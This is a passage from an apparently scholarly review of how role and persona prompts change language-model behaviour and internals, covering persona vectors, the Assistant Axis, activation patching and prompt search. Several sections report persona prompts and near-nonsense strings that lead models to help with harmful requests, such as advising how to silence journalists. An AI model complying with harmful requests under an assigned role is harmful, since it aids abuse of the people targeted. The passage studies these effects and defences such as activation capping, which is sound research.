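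Another approach reads each persona's weight from the model's activations. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) expresses a hidden state as a blend of vectors, one for each persona, with shares that add up to one. After enough statements from one persona, that persona's share averaged 0.96. A test needs shares that don't depend on the answer's accuracy, and these don't. But nobody knows what probability a pretrained model initially assigns to each persona, so the paper couldn't check whether the shares were the right probabilities.

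Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, doubt that the formula suits post-trained models. They compared base models with their post-trained versions on real conversations. The base models assigned human replies about the same probability per token as their own replies, as a good mixture of human speakers should. The post-trained models assigned their own replies a much higher probability than the human ones. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model to use a single voice whatever the context. If so, a role prompt can hardly change the weights and must work in some other way.

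Professional roles may stay close to the assistant's voice. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of news articles in various roles, then showed the summaries to the same model without a role and asked whether it had written them. The model gave "yes" an average probability of 89% for the librarian's summaries and 5% for the pirate's. However, a news summary leaves a librarian little room to sound different from an assistant, and the two might differ more on other tasks.

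### Speaking as a character and acting on its values

A model can introduce itself as someone without behaving like that person. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Personascope*. Their adoption depth score measures whether the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so under pressure, such as when someone asks it to drop any role and say what it really is. Their value drift score mostly measures whether the character makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests or give callous answers to moral questions. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies.

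They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B as Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. They set up the characters with a system prompt or with biographical examples, and they also trained GPT-4.1 further to be Voldemort or Stalin. These are the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Further training, active only with a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
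| Further training | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples refused, while the one with the system prompt recommended turning the public against them.

The system prompt told the model who it was and instructed it to answer in character. When Berczi and colleagues cut the prompt to "You are Lord Voldemort", adoption depth was still 0.85, but value drift fell to 0.18. Drift was between 0.56 and 0.66 in four versions that kept some instruction to stay in character. Most of the change in values therefore depended on an explicit instruction. This fits poorly with a simple version of the character account, in which the name alone should be enough for the model to adopt Voldemort's values. It fits better with the view that the Assistant will use Voldemort's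 name and voice but needs a further instruction before it acts on his values.

The model mattered as much as the method. With a system prompt for Voldemort, Llama's adoption depth was 0.96 and Claude's was 0.35. When asked about its identity, Claude usually answered as itself and rarely refused.

Most of the scores come from only eight samples per question, and the phrasing of the questions could change them a lot. On one measure of whether Voldemort would explain away his knowledge of modern things, a leading question gave a score of 0.94 and an open one 0.55. Value drift measures only movement towards harm. Marie Curie scored high on depth and near zero on drift, which shows that the character is harmless but not whether the model reasoned as Curie would have. Testing that for a cardiologist or a tax lawyer would require a different scale, based on what people in those jobs prioritize.

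### A role as an ordinary instruction

A simpler explanation is that a role prompt gives the assistant instructions without changing its character. "You are a senior engineer" may be shorthand for instructions to go into detail, discuss trade-offs and put reliability before speed. The assistant would follow these the same way it follows a request for a table.

This could explain why roles gave deeper answers in the study by Ji and colleagues. It might also explain why those answers broke more of the explicit rules, because implied instructions would compete with stated ones. But a character with an expert's habits could produce the same pattern.

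Salomon and colleagues interpret their results in a similar way. They describe a persona as a "soft instruction" that competes with a model's ordinary tendency to help, and suggest that the persona was often the stronger influence in Claude and the weaker one in GPT-5.5. They say they did not measure this competition, and that other explanations, such as more training in role play, would predict the same behaviour.

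Their librarian is nevertheless hard to reduce to instructions about format, depth and priorities. Linnea's biography contained nothing about programming, but when Claude was asked for code, it once replied, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." The instruction reading could cover this reply by adding an implied command to do whatever Linnea would do. But a model can follow that command only by working out what Linnea is like, which makes the two readings almost the same. The readings differ clearly only when someone could list the implied instructions in advance.

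The most direct test is to replace the role with plain instructions of the same length that list everything the role seems to imply, then run both versions on the same questions. If the results match, the character adds nothing. If the role also changes things that aren't on the list, treating it as a set of instructions doesn't fully explain its effect.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, looked for such unrequested changes. They told the model that a user either liked or avoided risk, then had it choose for that user in unrelated matters, such as between a phone case in vivid tangerine and one in muted pewter. The user's attitude to risk changed the model's choice of colour. Even when the prompt said that the user had no preference in the unrelated matter, the attitude to risk shifted the choice probabilities by more than 15 percentage points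 in 38% to 76% of 477 test scenarios across five open models. When the prompt stated a definite preference, shifts that large occurred in at most 3.6% of scenarios.

An instruction about risk should not affect colour choices, especially when another instruction says that colour doesn't matter. Traits that appear together look more like a character, but they could also come from associations between words, since risk and bright orange are both intense. Ren and colleagues found that a user's patience affected choices between horizontal and vertical layouts, which don't differ in intensity, but some other association could explain this. Their prompts also described a user for the model to imitate and did not tell the model who it was.

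Repeated answers to the same question offer another test, because one character's habits should tend to appear together. Suppose the specialist states uncertainty in 80% of answers and asks a follow-up question in 80%, while the performer does each in 20%. If the two characters are equally likely, each habit appears in half of all answers. If the habits are independent, as they might be if the assistant were following two separate instructions, both appear in 25% of answers. If each answer instead comes from one of the two characters, and the habits are independent within each character, both appear in 34% (0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 4%). A researcher would have to compare answers of similar length, since a longer answer has more room for both habits.

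## What happens inside the model when it is given a role

When a prompt tells a model to be a cardiologist, researchers can't tell from the model's answers whether a cardiologist persona has replaced the Assistant or the Assistant is following implied instructions to sound like a cardiologist. They can investigate further if they can read and overwrite the model's activations.

If adding a vector to a model's activations makes it talk like a pirate, the vector is sufficient to produce pirate talk, but the prompt "You are a pirate" may work in some other way. To find out whether the prompt depends on the vector, researchers have to keep the prompt, remove the vector and check whether the model stops talking like a pirate. Most experiments so far have added something to the activations, and only a few have removed something.

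### Persona vectors

The best-known method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe how it works. For a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, the researchers use five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The model answers the same 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 100 answers of each kind. They average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the answers, and subtract one average from the other:

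v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Steering the model means adding a multiple of this persona vector, v, to the residual stream, h, at each token of a new answer, so that h becomes h + αv. A negative α weakens the trait. Suppose activations had only two entries, with averages of (5, 2) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. The persona vector would be the difference, (4, 0), and steering with α = 0.5 would add (2, 0) at every token.

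The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as the subjects of the questions, but keeps every difference between them. If the sycophantic answers are also more enthusiastic, the vector will include enthusiasm. Because the averages cover the answer's tokens, they also reflect words the model has already written. A persona vector therefore describes a model in the middle of a flattering answer, and may not explain much about how the prompt made it start flattering.

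Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, tested whether role prompts move activations along vectors of this kind. They used replies in online support forums to make vectors for three parts of empathy: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and inviting them to say more. Adding a vector raised the score for that part of empathy in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then compared roles such as "engineer" and "cynical person" with the neutral role of "person".

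The cynical role lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by up to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2, but no role changed the cosine between the activations and the matching vector by more than 0.055. Together, the three vectors accounted for only about 3% of the squared distance that roles moved the activations.

Three empathy vectors could hardly cover most of the change a role makes, because a role changes vocabulary and subject matter as well as empathy. The 3% they do cover is far more than the roughly 0.07% that three random directions among Llama's 4,096 dimensions would cover. Ha and colleagues also took the vectors from the last token of each forum reply but averaged over whole answers when they measured the roles, which may have reduced the match.

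The cosines are better evidence. In Llama and Mistral, steering moved the score and the cosine together, but roles often moved the score with little change in the cosine. A role prompt can apparently make a model less empathetic without moving it far along the vector researchers would use to do the same.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole roles instead of single traits. They chose 275 roles, from editors and lawyers to ghosts and hives, and tested them on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each role had five system prompts, and each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the tested model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations for full and partial role-playing separately,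 which produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The roles were in much the same order along this direction in each model, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered as themselves, their activations were almost at the consultant end.

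Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activation as the default Assistant minus its average activation across all the roles it fully played. They tested the axis's effect on 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models usually accepted these roles while still describing themselves as AI. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made them claim another identity more often. For example, Qwen normally gave its real name when asked for it as a debugger. With a push, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. It wrote "I pray to the god of the code" when the push was stronger.

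The axis partly supports the idea that a role selects a character. It also suggests that many professional roles stay close to the Assistant, which fits the finding that a Llama model took a librarian's news summaries for its own. But the axis measures only distance from the Assistant, not which character the model has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers when Lu and colleagues followed the role prompt with a harmful request.

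Activations also move along the axis when nobody has assigned a role. In simulated conversations without a system prompt, Qwen, Gemma and Llama drifted away from the Assistant end when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in a model's position. What the user has just written can therefore work against a developer's role prompt.

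The axis seems to have roots in pretraining. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in the base version of Gemma, but they had given it answers written by the post-trained version. Both models would probably represent the character in those answers similarly, whether or not either would adopt that character itself. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, they steered base models towards the Assistant and had them complete "My job is to". The models then described more supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and less religious work.

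### How much of the Assistant remains

*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. The study compared a small Gemma model acting as the default Assistant, playing four assigned roles, and writing stories with their own characters. Features that make the model behave like the Assistant were active, on average, in 83% of samples from the Assistant, 51% from the roles and 2% from the story characters.

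In one test, the model had the role of Lyra, an elven archivist. It normally opened by describing Lyra adjusting her spectacles and smoothing a velvet robe. When the researchers turned down a feature connected with vivid narration, the reply became "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." It kept the name and job but lost the theatrical manner. The role prompt hadn't changed, so this is evidence that its effect on style depended on the feature. The result favours the view that the Assistant plays a part, rather than being replaced by another character, though only four roles were tested, which is too few to say how general this is.

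A role can also leave a model's internal representation of what is true largely unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a system prompt made models identify as a historical character every time. Yet even after further training in the role, Llama 3.3 70B's representations of false beliefs from the character's era moved only 0.05 towards its representations of true statements. By comparison, training that made models broadly misaligned moved the representations of a related set of falsehoods by 0.28.

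### Tracing a changed answer

Vectors in the residual stream combine the outputs of many components. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, tried to identify which components cause a role to change the model's answer.

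Researchers gave small Llama and Qwen models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with system prompts such as "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student". For each pair of roles, they kept the questions that the model got right only under the first. They then ran the model with the second prompt, replaced one component's activations with those from the first prompt, and measured how much the correct letter's score rose relative to the average score of all four letters.

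In the main model, a one-billion-parameter Llama, the early MLPs (layers 1 to 3) and the attention heads in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the output, so they must have acted through later components. Several heads attended especially to words for race. When Poonia and Jain ran the "Asian student" prompt with early MLP activations from the "good student" prompt, those heads attended much less to the role word.

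These results suggest part of how the role word affects the answer. Early MLPs seem to process its meaning, and attention heads in the middle layers carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it influences the choice of letter. The prompts usually differed in a single word, so it is unsurprising that the differences between the two runs began there. The more informative result is that so much of the effect passed through a few middle layers.

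It is less clear that the route explains a change in reasoning ability, because the roles hardly changed the total number of correct answers:

| Roles compared | Right only under the first | Right only under the second | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good student, bad student | 272 | 245 | 27 |
| Good student, sharp student | 71 | 72 | −1 |
| White student, Black student | 188 | 157 | 31 |
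| Helpful assistant, White student | 300 | 246 | 54 |

Even in the last row, the net difference is less than 0.4% of the questions, because most of the changes cancelled out, as they do when researchers reword a prompt. Many of these questions may have been near-ties, where any small disturbance could change the answer.

Poonia and Jain found that a "White student" role gave better answers when its activations were replaced with those from a neutral "helpful assistant", and concluded that the racial term had introduced a bias that hampered reasoning. But they had kept only questions that the neutral role got right and the "White student" got wrong, so the replacement was almost certain to help. On the 246 questions that only the "White student" got right, it would presumably have made the answers worse.

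### Heads that carry style

Izawa and colleagues looked for where persona vectors enter the residual stream. They calculated vectors for six traits, including evil, humorous and passionate, before and after each attention and MLP block. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector's direction changed sharply after the attention heads in layer 20 and then stayed about the same through the remaining layers. The same thing happened at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Within each of these layers, the same three heads contributed most to every trait, though Llama has 1,024 heads across all its layers.

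They then left the trait-inducing system prompts in place and set the outputs of the selected heads in Qwen to zero, starting with layer 20 and continuing with layers 15 and 19. The trait scores fell sharply, while removing random heads had no such effect. The answers remained coherent, and accuracy on MMLU held steady. This is some of the best evidence that a prompt's effect depends on particular components, although the full drop involved removing more than the three heads in layer 20.

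The drop after removing the heads still doesn't establish what they do. They might carry the traits, or they might respond to any instruction about manner. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Later parts of a model can also partly compensate for missing heads, to a degree that varies with the input, so the size of the drop depends on this compensation as well as on what the heads contributed.

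In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, heads of this kind were spread over several layers. The six traits are also mostly manners of speaking, while the role of a tax lawyer involves subject matter and priorities too. The experiment doesn't show whether those pass through the same heads, or how these heads relate to the lexical task heads, which represent what kind of answer a prompt calls for.

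### As X, do Y

Most role prompts come with a task, and the model has to combine the two. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether it does so by something like addition. The design uses four prompts for each combination of role and task:

| | Neutral task | Chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral role | As a thoughtful person, give advice on a difficult decision | As a thoughtful person, write a haiku about Monday mornings |
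| Chosen role | As Yoda, give advice on a difficult decision | As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings |

Let h be the residual-stream vector at a given layer and position. The role's contribution is the change in h when only the role changes, and the task's contribution is the change when only the task changes:

Δ_role = h(Yoda, advice) − h(neutral, advice)

Δ_task = h(neutral, haiku) − h(neutral, advice)

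If the contributions simply add, the vector for Yoda's haiku should be

h(neutral, advice) + Δ_role + Δ_task

Suppose each vector has two entries, and the neutral prompt gives (1, 1), Yoda's advice gives (3, 1) and the neutral haiku gives (1, 4). Subtracting the neutral prompt's vector from the other two leaves a contribution of (2, 0) from Yoda and (0, 3) from the haiku. Adding both contributions to the neutral prompt's vector predicts (3, 4) for Yoda's haiku. If the real vector is (3.2, 4.1), the interaction, the part that addition misses, is (0.2, 0.1).

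Xu replaced the real vector with the predicted one and let the model finish its computation. Xu then measured the effect on the next ten tokens using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If one distribution gives a token a 100% chance and the other gives it 5%, the divergence is about 3.

In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the median divergence at the last token of the prompt was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. The prediction was more accurate at the first two tokens of the answer, where the median divergences at layer 14 were 0.05 and 0.06. The pattern was similar in two small Qwen models and in tests with longer roles, such as an experienced doctor or a head chef. So the contributions of role and task roughly add in the early and middle layers, near the start of the answer.

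A low divergence can also have a duller explanation. If the output barely depends on the vector at that position and layer, even a poor prediction will do little damage. Xu's behavioural check suggests that this was part of the story. The check counted answers that contained at least one word or phrase associated with the role, such as "redundancy" for an engineer or "diagnosis" for a doctor. It covered 24 combinations of role and task, with changes made at the last prompt token in layer 14:

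| Condition | Answers with a role marker |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no change | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Predicted sum substituted | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Role's contribution subtracted | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Role text deleted from the prompt | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

According to Xu, the substitution preserved the role's content. But subtracting the role preserved it just as well, whereas in a good test it should have made the markers much rarer. The check is therefore weak evidence for the additive account and much better evidence that the markers depend on the role text being somewhere in the prompt. Some of the markers also appear in the role descriptions, so a model could score partly by copying.

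### Why one vector can't replace the text

Xu then tested whether the stored sum could replace the role text. The prompt began "As a thoughtful person", and Xu inserted the sum for the intended role at the last prompt token. If that vector contained everything the role contributes, the model should have continued much as it would with the full role. The insertion reduced the median divergence from that target only from 3.05 to 2.84, or about 7%.

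Even the real vector from the full prompt reduced the divergence only to 2.64, so the additive approximation was not the main reason for the failure. Inserting predicted vectors at several layers didn't help either, and with seven or nine layers the divergence was back above 3.

Xu concluded that later tokens keep attending to the role text. The role's keys and values stay in the cache at every layer, while a vector inserted at one position gives later tokens only that position to attend to and doesn't change the layers below it. This also explains why subtracting the role at one position made so little difference, since the model could still get it from the original text.

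The evidence for this explanation is indirect. A model that has already written "redundancy" may keep sounding like an engineer because of its own earlier words. A more direct test would block attention heads from attending to the role text after the first few words of the answer. If the rest of the answer sounded less like an engineer's, the role text must still have been contributing, and if it didn't, the opening words were enough to maintain the role.

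Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how much a prompt changes a model's activations at each token of an answer. They took answers the model had written when instructed to show a trait, ran them through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations at each token. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Adding the same persona vector at every token does not reproduce this pattern. At the layer where they added such a vector, it made the activations less similar to those under the prompt than they were without steering.

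They then trained a replacement that adjusts its strength at each token and acts at every layer. The table gives average scores, out of 100, for three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), at settings where the answers were as coherent as with a prompt:

| Model | Standard persona vector, one layer | Trained replacement, all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
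| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Something other than text can have the same effect as a prompt, as long as it acts throughout the model and throughout the text. Xu's vector, by contrast, acted at one position. A simpler version of the intervention, which added a trained vector of constant strength at every layer, scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6. It did about as well without imitating the token-by-token pattern, so a high trait score doesn't guarantee that an intervention works the way the prompt does. Neither version could reproduce the effect of every formatting instruction the researchers tried, which suggests that some prompts need more than one direction per layer.

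### Prompts found by working backwards

If a direction in the activations produces a trait, a computer can search for text that moves the activations along it. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, looked for prompts that would make models less sycophantic, less prone to hallucination and less focused on short-term rewards. For a prompt t, with activation e(t) at its last token, and a vector v for the unwanted trait, the search tried to maximise

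f(t) = −(e(t) · v) / ‖e(t)‖

This score is high when the activation points away from the trait. The search began with 100 prompts of eight tokens each. It used the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the score, tried some of them, kept the best prompts and repeated this 1,000 times. A second term in the score penalised tokens to which the model assigned low probability, to favour natural text.

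On the sycophancy test, the model chooses between an answer that agrees with the user's stated view and one that doesn't. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 72% of the time with no added prompt and 71% with an ordinary request for honesty. The best prompts from the search brought this down to 50%, so the user's view no longer had a consistent effect. When the search used a random direction instead of the sycophancy vector, agreement was 74%, so the choice of direction mattered.

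Many of the prompts made no sense. One that reduced Llama's sycophancy was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," and one against hallucination began "Ikea Good Donation show indicators". When the search started from a sensible sentence, the results were more readable:

| Starting prompt | Error rate | Prompt found by the search | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully. | 71% | question. It is essential to correct misconceptions | 52% |
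| I will provide an objective and unbiased evaluation. | 72% | 000 I will provide an accurate and detailed | 54% |
| Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence. | 72% | Let's examine the process step by step. | 59% |

The two prompts in the first row mean almost the same thing to a person, yet their error rates differ by 19 points. A prompt's effect on a model evidently depends on how its tokens change the activations, which a person can't reliably predict from the prompt's meaning. Someone who found the Confederate newspaper prompt by trial and error might attribute its effect to the honesty of editors, but that explanation would probably be wrong.

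Some of the prompts worked more crudely. The sycophantic answer was often labeled A, and certain prompts contained the letter b, which made the model more likely to choose B. Saini and colleagues attribute this to attention heads that copy earlier tokens. A model could score 50% either because it no longer defers to the user or because its answers no longer depend on the question. Other prompts came closer to the intended effect, making words such as "However" more likely and "Yes" less likely.

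The search doesn't show that meaning is irrelevant, since it was designed to find exceptional strings, and ordinary instructions also changed behaviour in several of the tests. The researchers also seem to have chosen prompts by their scores on the kind of held-out questions they reported, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. All three tests were about suppressing a trait, so they don't show whether a nonsense string could make a model answer as a tax lawyer would.

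### From the role text to the answer

Steering a model with a vector can change its behavior without showing how a role prompt does so. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a single vector strongly influenced which tasks Gemma 3 27B chose under an evil persona prompt. The vector also worked on the default Assistant, which had no persona prompt, so it must act on something that exists with or without a role. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable. Finding a vector that works therefore does not prove that the model uses it.

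Another limitation is which models were studied. Poonia and Jain, and Xu, used models with one to three billion parameters, and the main results on style heads come from models with seven and eight billion. Lu and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion, but they studied directions, not the components that produce them. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Claude or GPT models, so there is no explanation based on the models' internals for why Claude Opus 4.8 wrote disclaimers as Linnea the librarian and GPT-5.5 did not.

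The studies also used different models and prompts and measured different outcomes, so their results can't simply be combined. The early MLPs in a one-billion-parameter Llama responded to single words such as "bad", while the style heads in Qwen responded to paragraph-long instructions to be evil or humorous. No study has yet traced one role sentence through one model, from its tokens to the heads that attend to them and then to a change in a particular answer.

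## What would count as explaining a prompt's effect

A complete trace of how one model processes one role sentence might not satisfy anyone as an explanation. Holtzman and Tan point out that the only fully faithful explanation of an answer is the whole computation behind it, and that everyone agrees this would be useless. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the computation, and people can disagree about what it should keep.

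### Prompting as behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan argued in July 2025 that dismissing prompting as alchemy is a category error because it confuses two activities. Prompt engineers look for the prompt that works best for one model and task, and they needn't know why it works. In what Holtzman and Tan call prompt science, researchers vary prompts to find regularities in a model's output and make falsifiable claims, for example that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Holtzman and Tan compare this work to that of plant breeders, who learned to bring out the traits they wanted long before anyone understood genes.

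To show how prompting and interpretability fit together, they borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr:

- The computational level covers what a system does and why.
- The algorithmic level covers the representations and processes it uses.
- The implementation level covers how the system physically carries them out.

Holtzman and Tan think prompting is most informative at the computational level. Their example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found that a model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did far worse with other shifts. They could connect its failures to its training text without looking inside the model.

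Interpretability does best at the implementation level. For example, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, and found that it adds numbers by converting them into rotations around a circle.

A computational question about role prompts is why a model treats "You are a cardiologist" as an instruction at all. An implementation question is which attention heads carry information about the role to the answer. An algorithmic question is whether the model switches character or follows implied instructions. Because that question is about the algorithm, experiments on answers and on activations both bear on it.

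### Regularities that don't last

Holtzman and Tan answer the objection that a regularity is worth little if it disappears when either the prompt's wording or the model changes.

They say chain-of-thought reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt have worked across model families, at least in large enough models. When a finding doesn't transfer, researchers learn that it was a quirk of one model. But these methods are broad and work in many wordings, while a single role sentence is much narrower. Expert roles improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro for Gemini 2.0 Flash but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so by this standard the gain was a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

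They argue that a model with little context has to infer a great deal, including who is writing, from small cues in the wording. Researchers can then use its sensitivity to wording to find out which cues it uses. If they are right, any one cue should matter less when the prompt supplies more context. Zhou and colleagues' finding that a trait lost most of its effect inside a full personal profile fits this, although longer text might dilute a trait for other reasons. The *Brittlebench* result, in which runs of extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by more than six points, fits less well. It is easy to think of an explanation after any drop in score, such as that the spaces suggested a careless writer.

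The sceptic's objection also applies to work on model internals. Later studies of clock arithmetic found that networks can learn several strategies for it, so a mechanism found in one network may be absent from another. But a behavioural finding can have the generality the sceptic wants. The cipher result, for example, points to a cause, how often a shift appears in the training text, and implies that other models trained on similar text should also fail on rare shifts.

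### Four tests

In the version of their paper for the NeurIPS conference, Holtzman and Tan warn that people can easily overestimate how well they understand a model, because they confuse what words mean to them with what the same words mean to the model. Roles invite this mistake, since everyone already has an idea of how a cardiologist talks. An explanation of a role's effect should therefore pass four tests:

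- It predicts what will happen with wordings nobody has tried.
- It names a cause that someone can change, and the effect changes too.
- It holds in other models.
- It says when the effect will fail.

None of the four main accounts of prompt effects passes them all:

| Account | Predicts new wordings | Names a changeable cause | Holds in other models | Says when it will fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
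| Bound on the change in probability | Only how large a change could be | Partly | Same trend in 11 small models | No |
| Task heads | Not without running the model | Yes, for some failed prompts | Studied in 13 models, but the heads have to be found again in each | Partly: when the signal is weak or another task competes |
| Choice of a character | Only in broad terms | Yes for training, less clearly for prompts | Partly: the same role takes hold far more in some models | Rarely |
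| Persona directions | Not without running the model | Yes | The main direction does, others less so | Partly |

Liu and Chu found that their bound tracks behaviour to some extent. They compared it with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how much a model's answers depend on the prompt template. Within a model family, models with a lower average bound tended to be less sensitive. However, each family included only two or three models, and a user can't learn from a comparison between models which of two wordings is riskier.

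The conclusion about task heads depends partly on the lists of descriptive words used to find them, and Yang and colleagues admit that these lists are subjective. They found comparable heads when they had several language models write the lists instead.

Persona directions do best on the question of a changeable cause. Lu and colleagues gave models 1,100 combinations of a role and a harmful request, such as an eco-extremist asked how to disrupt businesses. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the requests alone. The researchers then left the roles in place but stopped the activations from moving too far from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis:

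h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves an activation at position 2 up to 5 and leaves one at 7 unchanged. With this cap on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on four benchmarks.

Much of these roles' effect therefore depended on the activations leaving the Assistant's usual range. Lu and colleagues seem to have chosen the layers and the threshold using results on these same prompts, so the 60% may be somewhat inflated.

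The axis is less useful for predicting what a given role will do. After a model had answered one harmless question in a role, its position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it then answered harmful ones, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance. Directions beyond the main one also generalize less across models. The third most important direction in Gemma was nearly at right angles to the third in both Qwen and Llama.

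The character account is the hardest to refute, because its supporters can attribute most strange errors to the network's inability to portray the Assistant well. But Marks and colleagues say it would count against the account if the network produced text that served some purpose other than portraying the character, as if an author had hidden a coded message in the dialogue.

Some near-nonsense strings make a model comply with harmful requests. One explanation is that such a string exploits a fault in the network, which still portrays the Assistant, but badly, as a drunk author might. This may be right, but it doesn't let us predict which strings will have this effect. It also would not have helped anyone predict that a phrase about a Confederate newspaper would make Llama less sycophantic.

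### Predicting which wording will work

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) presents PromptSET, a benchmark for predicting the effects of new wordings. It uses 11,469 questions from TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and HotpotQA, where answers require combining several facts. Two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-nemo, wrote nine rewordings of each question and answered every version. The task is to predict from a prompt's text whether a model will answer it correctly.

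The published scores imply that the models answered a little under half of the TriviaQA prompts correctly, and about 11% of the HotpotQA prompts. These are the accuracies of the best method on each set, next to those of someone who always predicts a wrong answer:

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best method tested | 66% | 71% |
| Always predicting failure | 52% to 55% | 89% |

The HotpotQA comparison is a little unfair to the method, because always predicting failure doesn't help anyone find a wording that works. When the method predicted success, it was right about 21% of the time, roughly twice the success rate of a prompt picked at random.

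Razavi and colleagues also had the language models themselves classify each prompt by whether they could answer it. Llama's scores imply that it classified about 97% of the TriviaQA prompts as answerable.

Even the 66% probably overstates how well anyone can predict the effect of wording. A program that can identify hard questions will do well on this benchmark even if it ignores phrasing. A stricter test would use only questions that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others, and would require predicting which of two wordings will succeed.

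Some of the rewordings also changed the question. One original question was which city the Blue and White Niles meet in, and the answer is Khartoum. The new version was about the "geographical location", and the model's reply, "Sudan's confluence", counted as wrong.

Researchers have predicted the effects of roles more accurately when they first measured a related model. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used a base model to predict persona effects in its post-trained version.

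### Asking the model for its reasons

A model that can't tell in advance whether it will answer correctly might still be able to explain afterwards why it answered as it did. Claude often gives reasons without being asked. In the role of Linnea, it held back and explained that it was a research librarian, not a software developer. This explanation is plausible for the role, but it is a report of the cause only if it depends on whatever made Claude hold back.

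*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this requirement grounding. A description of an internal state is grounded if a different state would have produced a different description. A true description can fail this test. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because it learned to from its training data.

To test for grounding, Lindsey needed to know what was in Claude's activations, so the experiment added known concepts to them. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for that word. Lindsey told Claude that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added one of these vectors, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported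 an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly.

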